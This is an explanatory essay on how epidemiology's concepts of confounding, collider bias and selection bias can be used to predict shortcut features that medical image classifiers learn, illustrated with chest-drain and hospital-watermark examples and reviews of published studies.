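# Can Epidemiology's Theory of Confounding Predict the Shortcuts That AI Models Learn?

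## What is confounding, and what does it mean for a model to learn a shortcut?

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and the tube shows up on the next X-ray. A model trained to recognise collapsed lungs from a hospital's stored X-rays can score well by recognising the tube instead. Such a model will miss a patient with a collapsed lung who has no tube yet.

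Epidemiologists, who study what causes disease in populations, have worried about this kind of problem for more than a century. They call its best-known form confounding, in which two things go together in the data because something else causes both. Machine-learning researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data through a connection that does not hold where the model will be used. Both confounding and shortcuts depend on how the data were produced, including who fell ill, whom the doctors treated or scanned, and whose records were included. If epidemiology can describe those processes well enough, it should be possible to name a model's shortcuts in advance.

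### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for a label such as "pneumothorax". In supervised training, the program learns from labelled images. For each batch of images, it computes scores, measures how far they are from the labels, and slightly adjusts its parameters (internal numbers, often many millions of them) in the direction that would have reduced the error. The trained model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the label Y given the image X, in the notation of *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019). Developers then check the model on a test set of labelled images held back from training.

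This procedure is not specific to lungs. Training favors any pattern of pixels that lowers the average error, so a model can learn to use any feature that adds information to the visible signs of the disease. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imagined model that makes no errors on its training data. If the data are biased, the model reproduces the bias. A shortcut can therefore arise even when training is done carefully, and a test set from the same hospital will not expose it, because its images contain the same tubes.

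Such a model can look very good. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. A tube is visible in 80 of those 100 and in only 10 of the other 900. A model that detects only tubes classifies 970 of the 1,000 correctly. The usual summary score in this field is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5, and the tube detector gets about 0.89. But it misses all 20 untreated collapsed lungs, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, is zero. In an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, it gives every patient the same score, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

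### Open and blocked paths

Epidemiologists reason about where such features come from by drawing causal diagrams (technically, directed acyclic graphs), in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) introduced the profession to a formal version developed in research on expert systems and robotics. A path is any unbroken route from one variable to another, along the arrows or against them. A path is open if it lets a statistical association pass between the variables at its ends, and blocked if it does not. Whether a path is open depends on the shape of its parts, and there are only three shapes.

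The simplest path is a chain. Air pollution makes children's airways more reactive, and reactive airways trigger asthma attacks. This path is open, so pollution and asthma are associated. Comparing only children whose airways are equally reactive closes the path, and pollution then no longer helps to predict asthma, assuming it affects asthma in no other way.

Two things can also be correlated because they share a common cause. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives the example of smoking, which leads people to carry matches and also causes lung cancer. Carrying matches predicts cancer without causing it, because the path from matches back to smoking and on to cancer is open. Comparing smokers only with smokers, and non-smokers only with non-smokers, closes this path.

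Unlike a common cause, a common effect blocks the path between two variables until the analyst selects on it. For example, suppose a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. The path between them through heart disease is blocked, but it opens when the analyst looks only at heart patients. A heart patient without the variant must have fallen ill from something else, and smoking is a likely candidate, so among heart patients, people without the variant smoke more. Selecting on a consequence of the common effect also opens the path, as Hernán and colleagues show with a diuretic that doctors prescribe after diagnosing heart disease. Datasets are often limited to patients who received some drug or test, which can select on the underlying disease without anyone intending it.

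A diagram can rule out an association more reliably than it can show that one exists. If no open path connects two variables, they should be independent. If an open path does connect them, Greenland and colleagues say only that an association is possible, because several open paths can cancel each other out. The size of a bias also depends on how strong each arrow is, which the diagram doesn't show. In a small dataset, two unrelated variables can be associated by chance, and a classifier can learn that association even though no diagram would have predicted it.

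### The biases and their names

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither causes the other. Morabia's *History of the modern epidemiological concept of confounding* retells an example that Greenwood made up in 1935. Half the patients in one group die, and one in twenty die in another. Inoculation makes no difference in either group. But most of the inoculated people are in the safer group, and most of the others are in the group with the higher death rate, so when the groups are pooled, 9% of the inoculated die, compared with 46% of the rest.

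The idea of confounding is older than the word. In the 1850s, John Snow had to argue that the London customers of two water companies differed only in their water before he could blame the water for cholera. The word comes from the Latin for pouring together. *The history of confounding* (Vandenbroucke, 2002) traces its use in research design to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who deliberately mixed effects in agricultural experiments to simplify them, and its present sense, in which the mixing is unwelcome, to the sociologist Leslie Kish in 1959. Morabia finds the word in epidemiology articles and textbooks from the 1970s.

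Confounding by indication is distortion that arises because the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Hernán and colleagues give an example from HIV care. Doctors tend to treat patients with low immune cell counts, and those patients have more virus in their blood anyway, so a drug that did nothing could appear to raise the amount of virus. Hernán and colleagues also note that statisticians and econometricians sometimes call this phenomenon selection bias.

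A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it or adjusting for it can make them associated. The classic medical example is hospital admission. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, pointed out that two diseases unrelated in the population can be associated among inpatients if both lead to admission. Price and Wharton (2023), in *Why Entanglement?*, a physics essay that borrows the idea, simplify this to a ward that admits only patients with virus A or virus B. Everyone there who lacks A has B, but avoiding one virus doesn't cause the other. Price and Wharton trace the point back at least to the economist A. C. Pigou in 1911.

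For three decades, Berkson's argument rested on arithmetic, without a measured case. David Sackett, a clinical epidemiologist, and colleagues then tested it on household interviews with 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) reports the results as relative odds, where 1 means no association. Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints had relative odds of 1.06 in the whole sample and 4.06 among the recently hospitalised. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the relative odds fell from 1.89 to 0.37. The data are thin, since the 4.06 rests on five people who had both conditions and the 0.37 on one. Still, the two examples moved in opposite directions. A diagram that shows hospital admission as a collider is a reason to expect a false association, but it isn't always enough to predict the direction.

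Selection bias is distortion caused by how cases come to be included in the data. For example, Castro and colleagues observe that dermatologists biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a set of skin images with biopsy results does not represent moles in general. Referral bias is distortion that arises because patients are sent to a clinic, scanner or test for reasons related to their illness. Sackett called it "referral filter bias" and gave the example of hypertension at the Cleveland Clinic, a specialist centre. Rare forms with an identifiable cause are overrepresented there because ordinary doctors treat the common cases themselves.

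Referral filter bias and Berkson's bias are listed in the appendix to Sackett's paper, which he called a first draft of a catalogue. It has 56 entries, 35 of them about sampling and measurement. Sackett asked readers to send in more, and the catalogue grew. Chavalarias and Ioannidis searched over 17 million PubMed articles and found 235 terms for biases, according to EASE's *Classification of biases in medical research* (2010). Heneghan (2025), in *Catalogue of Bias*, describes a two-day meeting of the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in December 2025 to update the list Sackett began.

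A list of 235 names records what has gone wrong before, but a new dataset may go wrong in a way that nobody has named. The 2004 paper by Hernán and colleagues is more useful for prediction because it sorts the names by the shape of the causal diagram. An association that is not the effect under study has to come from the outcome acting on the measured exposure, from a common cause, or from selecting on a common effect. Volunteer bias, loss of patients to follow-up and Berkson's bias all come from selecting on a common effect. "Healthy worker bias" covers both a confounding problem, when researchers compare workers with the general public, and a selection problem, when they study only people still at work. *Selection Bias Without Colliders*, a 2017 commentary, qualifies this scheme. It points out that when the exposure has an effect, restricting a study by a variable that affects the outcome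 can bias the result even if the variable is not a collider.

### Estimating an effect and predicting a label

Epidemiologists use this theory to find out what a treatment or exposure does, whereas a classifier is built for a different purpose. To check for confounding, Greenland and colleagues erase every arrow that leaves the exposure, then look for an open path that still connects it to the disease. Any such path would confound the estimate of the exposure's effect, so the analyst tries to close it.

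For a classifier, no open path is a nuisance, because training rewards correct labels and an association through a common cause is as useful for predicting them as any other. In Greenwood's pooled data, the risk of death is 46% for the uninoculated and 9% for the inoculated, so a model given only inoculation status would do well to predict a higher risk for the uninoculated, even though the inoculation is worthless. The chest drain is not a confounder in the strict sense, because it is part of an open causal chain in which the collapsed lung causes the drain and the drain causes a bright line on the X-ray. An epidemiologist asking whether drains harm patients would treat the severity of the illness as the confounder. The classifier's label is the illness itself, so the drain is informative because doctors use it to treat that illness. The whole account of open paths therefore carries over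 from epidemiology, and confounding in the strict sense is one part of it.

A model can be right to use features other than the disease itself. Age, for example, is visible in a brain scan and is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so Jones and colleagues argue that a model should use it. Their rule of thumb is to imagine the deployment setting, meaning the place and point in care where the trained model will be used, and ask whether the path would still exist there. The path between age and Alzheimer's would, while the one involving the tube depends on whether the model reads X-rays taken before or after treatment. It is impossible to determine from the images and labels alone whether a path should be kept. Jones and colleagues show this by constructing pairs of cases in which the same pattern of data arises once from a path worth keeping and once from a path worth removing, so that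 one can distinguish them only by knowing how the data came about. Vandenbroucke reaches a similar view from the history of epidemiology, where reasoning about confounders is "almost entirely an a priori process".

That makes the idea testable. From a description of how a dataset came about, a researcher can draw the diagram and list everything visible in the images that has an open path to the label. The researcher then crosses out whatever will have the same connection to the label in the deployment setting. This leaves a list of wrong features, made before anyone has looked at the model. The last step is to check whether the trained model uses the features on that list, and whether it uses wrong ones that the list left out.

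## How does a bias in the data become a feature that a model uses?

Making such a list requires a rule for deciding which features are wrong. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) was the first attempt to state one with causal diagrams. Its example is a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The model is trained on X-rays from four hospitals, and other hospitals will use it too. Some of the four treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each puts its own watermark in the corner of its images, so the watermark helps to predict the disease.

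Bellamy and colleagues sort the features of such an image by their open paths to the label. Cloudy patches in the lungs are a non-shortcut feature because every open path between them and COVID-19 is conserved, meaning that it exists in both training and deployment. The watermark is a shortcut feature. At least one of its open paths is not conserved, because a new hospital has a different watermark or none. The number of ribs is an irrelevant feature, with no open path to COVID-19. Given enough data, a model will stop using the number of ribs on its own, but it will keep using both the cloudy patches and the watermark because both predict the label.

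### Where the path can run

In the watermark example, the feature is an effect of the label, because COVID-19 influences which hospital admits the patient and the hospital determines the watermark. Bellamy and colleagues also draw a diagram in which the feature and the label share a cause during training but not in deployment. Suppose crowded cities have more infections and their hospitals happen to buy one brand of scanner. The look of that scanner's images would predict infection, but not if the model were used in a region where crowding is unrelated to which scanner hospitals buy.

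A feature can also cause the label in training but have no effect on it in deployment. This can happen because labels are often a person's judgment. For example, if the label is a radiologist's report, a technician's note on the film that says "fell off ladder" could make the radiologist more likely to report a fracture. The note would not influence the label at a hospital where surgeons confirm every fracture. Bellamy and colleagues do not claim that their diagrams are exhaustive, and they mention that paths through colliders could also produce shortcuts.

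A shortcut can have a causal connection to the label. The watermark is an effect of COVID-19, by way of hospital admission, but it is still a shortcut, because a causal connection can hold only in some places, just as a coincidence of purchasing can. The watermark therefore doesn't fit the causal definition of a shortcut, which *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) summarises as a feature with no causal connection to the label. This is one of three definitions the paper gives, and the field has not yet agreed on one.

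The weak point of the definition is the word "conserved". Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative definition of it and call their classification qualitative and informal. If a path counts as conserved whenever it exists in both places, then a watermark whose association with COVID-19 is half as strong at the new hospital would count, even though a model that relied on it would predict poorly there. If the association has to be exactly as strong in both places, even the cloudy patches would not count, since no two hospitals see their patients at exactly the same stage of illness.

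*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), a paper from outside medicine, gives a more precise definition. It splits a model's input into a core feature C and a spurious feature S. In training, S carries information about the label Y that C lacks, so P(Y|C,S) differs from P(Y|C). In deployment, the two are equal. Anyone with labelled data from both settings can check this, but developers rarely have such data before deployment, so they still need a diagram to make a forecast. Read strictly, the definition also excludes a feature whose association with the label reverses in deployment, although a reversal does more damage than the loss of the association.

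### Whether the image causes the label

How a shortcut arises also depends on where the labels came from. Castro and colleagues call a prediction task causal if the image causes the label, and anticausal if the label, or the disease it stands for, causes the image. They test this by asking whether the label would have changed if someone had edited the image beforehand. A radiologist outlining a brain tumour would have drawn a different outline on an edited scan, so the image causes the label. A laboratory's finding on a tissue sample would have stayed the same, so predicting it from an image is anticausal. Predicting a diagnosis from a photograph of a mole is causal if a dermatologist made the diagnosis by looking at the photograph, but anticausal if the diagnosis came from a biopsy. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests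 as well as the image.

In an anticausal task, the disease is one of several influences on the image, and the shortcuts come from the others. In a causal task, anything that influenced the annotator is a real cause of the label. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to copy how the annotators drew them rather than the true anatomy. Such a model can get the tumour's anatomy wrong even when it predicts its labels perfectly.

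The causal direction also limits what can change between training and deployment. In an anticausal task, the disease may be more or less common at the new site, or it may show up differently in the body. In a causal task, the patients may differ, or the annotators may follow other rules. A new scanner can affect both kinds of task. Castro and colleagues show that a different mix of patients does no harm in a causal task, provided that the training data cover the new patients and the model is flexible enough. A developer who knows how common the disease is at the new site can use Bayes' rule to correct an anticausal model. But there is no general remedy for new annotation rules or for a disease that shows up differently in the body.

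Jones and colleagues reach a similar classification from research on fairness. They divide an image into features that the disease produces and features that reveal which group the patient belongs to. The group may be an age band or a sex, but it may also be everyone scanned at a particular place, in which case the marks of that place's scanner count as group features. A dataset meets their "no-bias" criterion if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are available. Any open path between the group and the label breaks the criterion, and Jones and colleagues name three kinds of dataset bias after the point where the path arrives:

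- **Prevalence disparity:** the disease is more common in one group than in another. The COVID-19 watermark belongs here, with hospitals as the groups.
- **Presentation disparity:** the same disease looks different in different groups. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, its images show more advanced disease.
- **Annotation disparity:** the groups receive their labels by different standards. Software that extracts labels from written reports may work better in English than in Spanish, so a model could learn to associate the scanners of Spanish-speaking hospitals with the errors in their labels.

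Each of these can come from a direct cause or from selecting on a collider. The classification helps a researcher decide what to ask about a dataset, such as who refers the patients and who writes the labels.

### Four conditions for a shortcut

Together, these accounts imply that a model will learn a harmful shortcut when four conditions hold:

1. An open path connects the feature to the label in the training data.
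2. The feature leaves a trace in the input.
3. The trace improves prediction beyond what the true sign of the disease offers, or the model can learn it more easily than the true sign.
4. The path changes between training and deployment.

Someone who knows the clinic can judge the first and the last of these from a causal diagram. The diagram helps much less with the trace and the gain in prediction, which depend on the physics of imaging, the strength of each association and how networks learn. The theory of confounding by itself therefore yields only a list of candidates, some of which will be harmless because the model cannot detect them or because they do not improve its predictions.

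Some traces are much easier for a model to detect than others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes classifiers trained to recognise a patient's group from medical images. Across eleven combinations of dataset and group, their AUROC ranged from 0.642, not far above chance, to 0.986, nearly perfect. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) found that when the data are biased, the loss of diagnostic performance depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. People are poor judges of how easily a model can detect a trace. A watermark is easy to see and crop out, but Bellamy and colleagues note that scanners from different manufacturers also leave a signature invisible to the human eye.

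How much a shortcut improves prediction depends on how uncertain the diagnosis remains once the true sign is known. If cloudy lungs always settled the diagnosis, a watermark could not improve the prediction, and a model that predicted as well as possible would ignore it. Models should therefore be most likely to learn shortcuts where the visible signs of the disease are faint or ambiguous.

Networks also learn shortcuts that they don't need. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed this with a linear model. One of its 300 inputs always matched the label, so the model needed no other. Another input, the shortcut, matched the label in only 90% of the training cases, but its values were ten times as large. The model got all 1,000 training examples right. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label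 only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

The cause was the standard training procedure, which favours solutions that classify every example by a safe margin with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut's numbers were so large, a small weight on it was enough to classify most examples by that margin. The model handled the remaining 10% of training cases by memorising noise in the other inputs. Puli and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training objective so that it no longer favoured ever larger margins. *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) studies the same kind of situation, in which a robust model could do as well as any other on the training distribution, but training in practice produces a model that uses the shortcut.

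Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They made images containing a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied on its colour more than the statistically best classifier would, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. On simpler data, linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it. For the same reason, a network tends to rely too little on a small, faint lesion next to a large, obvious piece of equipment. A causal diagram has no place to record the size of an object in an image, so anyone using one to predict shortcuts has to consider availability separately.

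### The watermark in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how a shortcut can give the best possible predictions on the training data:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of disease before anyone looks at the lungs. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the lung sign is among people with the disease than those without it. Suppose cloudy patches appear in 80% of patients with COVID-19 and 20% of the others, so the ratio is 4. The model trains on 1,000 X-rays from Hospital A, where 40% of patients have COVID-19, and 1,000 from Hospital B, where 5% do.

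For a patient with cloudy lungs at Hospital A, the prior odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4 gives 2.67, which is a probability of 73%. At Hospital B the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and the same calculation gives 17%. A model that uses only the lungs has to give both patients 54%, the average over all cloudy lungs in the training data, but a model that also uses the watermark can give each patient the correct probability. If both models diagnose COVID-19 whenever the probability exceeds one half, the watermark raises accuracy from 80% to 87.5%.

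Now the developers install the model at Hospital C, where 40% of patients have COVID-19 but the images look like those of Hospital B, perhaps because both hospitals use the same software.

| Probability of COVID-19 given cloudy lungs | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 73% | 17% | 73% |
| Model that reads only the lungs | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Model that reads the lungs and the watermark | 73% | 17% | 17% |

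At Hospital C, the model that reads the watermark never gives a probability above one half. Out of 1,000 patients, it misses all 400 who have COVID-19, whereas the model that reads only the lungs misses 80. The AUROC would not reveal this, because it is 0.80 for both models. Every image there has the same watermark, which lowers all of the first model's scores without changing their order.

The model that uses only the lungs is also wrong at Hospital C, giving 54% where 73% is correct, but this error is easy to correct with the method Castro and colleagues describe. A developer who knows that the prevalence was 22.5% in the pooled training data and is 40% at Hospital C can adjust the odds accordingly, which changes the 54% to 73%. The same adjustment raises the other model's 17% to only 33%, because that model started from Hospital B's prevalence of 5% and the developer doesn't know that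 it did. Even the successful correction assumes that the likelihood ratio is still 4. If patients come to Hospital C earlier in their illness, fewer of them will have cloudy lungs, and adjusting for prevalence will not be enough.

Collecting more data from Hospitals A and B would not help, and it could make matters worse. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The total length is the length of the model's description plus, for each example, a length that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. With few examples, a simple model gives the shortest total. As examples accumulate, a more complicated model that predicts better gives the shortest total, because it saves more length on the examples than it adds to the model's description.

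They tested this on images of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large numbers. Each digit had a colour that tended to go with the label, and a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image served as a watermark for the source of the data. In some experiments, networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In others, they relied on shape at first and then abandoned it for a combination of features that included the watermark. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched closely followed the theory's predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. The watermarks in these experiments were hard to learn because the networks had to memorise many patterns. A single watermark on all of a hospital's images is much easier to learn, so a network would probably need less data to start using it.

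### A feature is wrong only for a given use

If the model is used only at Hospitals A and B, and the two prevalences don't change, there is nothing wrong with using the watermark. Cropping it out would lower accuracy from 87.5% to 80% for no benefit. The watermark becomes a shortcut if the model will also be used at Hospital C. Bellamy and colleagues accept that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the deployment settings under consideration. They advise developers to decide on those settings before training, work out which features are shortcuts relative to them, and remove those features from the data.

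The deployment setting can change over time even when the location doesn't. If the outbreak at Hospital A ends and the prevalence there falls to 5%, the building and the watermark will be the same, but the model will still give patients with cloudy lungs a 73% probability of disease when the correct answer is 17%.

A confounder that an epidemiologist would have to adjust for does not necessarily make a prediction worse. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, quote a textbook by Hernán and Robins, according to which "the concept of confounding does not even apply" to pure prediction. According to the review *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a common misunderstanding in the scientific literature is that prediction models include additional variables to avoid confounding.

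Treating a prediction problem as a causal one can make the predictions worse. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 others. In some runs the test group was older or younger than the training group. Removing the statistical effect of age from the inputs, as one might do to correct for confounding, made the predictions worse in every run, even when the two groups differed in age. Age was related both to smoking and to the other measurements, so removing its effect also removed useful information.

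Giving a model more information about the confounder is sometimes the best protection against a shift. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) discusses body mass index, which affects the heart's electrical signal and can also thicken the heart muscle. If a model receives only the signal, the correct prediction for that signal changes when new patients are heavier or lighter than those in the training data. If the model also receives the body mass index, the correct prediction for the same signal and index stays the same. In one of the paper's simulations, 40% of people in the training data had such a risk factor. When that share rose above 80%, a model without access to the risk factor did worse than chance, while a model with access performed as well as possible throughout.

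Blaas and colleagues also simulated a variable that is associated with the disease but doesn't cause it. Adding this variable could make the model less robust than leaving it out. Whether adding a variable makes a model more or less robust therefore depends on the causal diagram.

Confounders can still cause problems. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* describes a model that predicts a person's intelligence from a brain scan by picking up their age. The model's accuracy may fall in another group if age is related differently to the scan's features there. Even if the model stays accurate, a reader could mistake the result for a discovery about intelligence and the brain. The model may also be of no practical use, since asking people their age costs much less than scanning their brains.

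## Do models learn the treatment instead of the disease?

The term "confounding by indication" fits only some of the cases in which a model picks up on treatment, and the other cases lead to different mistakes. It seems the natural name for the chest drain problem, since doctors insert the drain because of the collapsed lung. Epidemiologists know this bias well. It came up in 38 of the 117 articles reviewed in *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, more than any other specific form of confounding.

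### How far the name fits

In the strict sense, confounding by indication requires a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, as in the HIV example. For a diagnostic model, the treatment is an effect of the label. This is closer to what epidemiologists call protopathic bias, which occurs when people take a drug for the symptoms of an undiagnosed disease. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes how painkillers become associated with advanced prostate cancer. The cancer tends to spread to the bones, and men take painkillers for the bone pain before they are diagnosed. In the scheme of Hernán and colleagues, this is a case of the outcome affecting the measured exposure.

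Doctors mostly treat people who have the disease, so the diagram implies that a visible treatment should raise a diagnostic model's score, and that the model should tend to miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The effect of treatment is harder to forecast for a prognostic model, which predicts what will happen to a patient. Treated patients were often sicker to begin with, which raises their predicted risk, but the treatment may also work, which lowers it. The diagram doesn't show which effect is larger.

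### The chest drain

The evidence on chest drains began when Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through a model's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network. Another researcher had trained it on NIH-CXR14, a public archive of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) that the model missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

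The team also used a simple clustering program to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest.

A gap in AUROC doesn't prove that the model used the drain. Collapsed lungs with a drain could be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as the collapse being larger to begin with. The gap could also come from the labels, which software extracted from written reports. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected these labels to be more accurate for patients with drains. If some lungs without a drain were wrongly labelled as collapsed, the model would seem to do worse on that group than it really did.

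Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with models trained on a different archive, CheXpert. They compared 300 X-rays without pneumothorax or a drain with two sets of 300 pneumothorax cases, one in which every patient had a drain and one in which none did. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The gap was larger on images from NIH-CXR14, which came from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. There, the AUROC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. Unlike a watermark, which no longer helps predict disease at a new hospital, a drain looks much the same everywhere. More training data did not remove the gap, which was 0.10 on CheXpert with 4,000 training images and 0.08 with 24,000.

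Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labeled the CheXpert images for drains, discarding any they could not agree on. Oakden-Rayner labeled the NIH-CXR14 images. Since none of the healthy comparison images contained a drain, the experiment could not show whether a drain causes false alarms.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. They found that the model's confidence that a patient had a pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was visible. This was true in patients with and without a pneumothorax, so the size of the collapse can't be the whole explanation.

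Newer models learn from images paired with radiologists' reports instead of from a fixed list of labels. A report on a treated patient is likely to mention both the collapsed lung and the drain, so the open path remains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six such models matched each X-ray more closely to "Chest Pneumothorax" or "Chest No Findings". On an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.45 on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing, so its performance had little room to fall on images without drains.

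The drain labels in this experiment are less reliable than in the earlier ones. Non-experts had labelled the pneumothorax cases by hand, but for all other images Sourget and colleagues used labels from a network they had trained on those same cases. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) reused the labels in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* and found a gap of only 0.840 to 0.812 in one of the six models. They also inspected five images labelled as having no drain and saw a drain in three of them. By their count, 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax were labelled as having a drain, which is implausibly high. Random labelling errors mix images with and without drains, so they are more likely to hide a gap than to create one.

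### What a missing drain does to the score

Bayes' rule, as in the watermark example, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in the training data 75% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and 1% of the others do. Suppose also that, among patients with the same diagnosis, having a drain is unrelated to how the lungs look. Then:

- A visible drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 75/1 = 75.
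- The absence of a drain multiplies them by 25/99, or about 0.25.

If an untreated patient's lungs alone would warrant a probability of 50% (odds of 1), the lack of a drain reduces the odds to 0.25, so the model gives a score of 20%. If the hospital acts on scores above 50%, the model will flag an untreated patient only when the lungs alone would warrant about 80%. Conversely, a patient whose lungs warrant only 5%, but who has a drain because of fluid around the lung, gets a score of 80%.

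These scores are correct on average for the archive but wrong in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. There, the absence of a drain carries no information, so the first patient's probability should still be 50%.

As with the watermark at Hospital C, the AUROC among untreated patients would not reveal the error, because the missing drain multiplies every patient's odds by the same 0.25. This suggests that the 0.77 reported by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is roughly how well the model could read the lungs, and that the drains inflated the result for everyone else. The direct harm to untreated patients comes from scores that are too low for the hospital's threshold. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the model would have learned to read lungs better without the drains to go by.

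Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain the shortcut similarly. Ordinary training, they argue, gives patients with and without a drain different starting probabilities of disease, which match how common the disease is in each group. They built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other patients had none. When tested on pneumothorax cases with drains and other patients without them, a DenseNet had an AUROC of 0.995. When only the patients without a pneumothorax had drains, its AUROC was 0.226, meaning that it ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with an untreated pneumothorax in 77% of pairs.

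The same comparison on a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, gave AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.496. Kina and Petersen also tried two large models that other groups had trained on medical images, adding only a small classifier to each. These did better on the hard comparison, with AUROCs of about 0.57 and 0.64, but both scored about 0.9 when the drain agreed with the disease.

The CheXpert figures probably exaggerate what would happen with ordinary data. Kina and Petersen used a network to label the drains and kept only the images on which it was most confident, so the remaining drains were easy for a network to detect. Still, networks are generally good at detecting tubes. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial model trained to find breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters, and its AUROC was above 0.99 for each. A small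 collapsed lung, however, may show only as a faint line. Hermann and colleagues would expect a network to rely too much on the equipment in this situation.

### Models that predict what will happen to a patient

The best-known prognostic case is a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the programs produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, and hospitals usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

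The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected that one error, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead only with models that people could understand, even though these were less accurate.

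Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Their new model mostly added up separate contributions from 46 features, such as age and heart rate, so a doctor could inspect each one. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it also gave patients with asthma a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who Caruana and colleagues suspect also received earlier and more aggressive care. Patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement got a lower risk too, which suggests that doctors skip this test for people who look healthy.

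Intensive care is a plausible explanation for the asthma pattern, but it rests on what doctors said about usual practice. None of the 46 features records intensive care, so the model's data can't confirm it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, suggests that people with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

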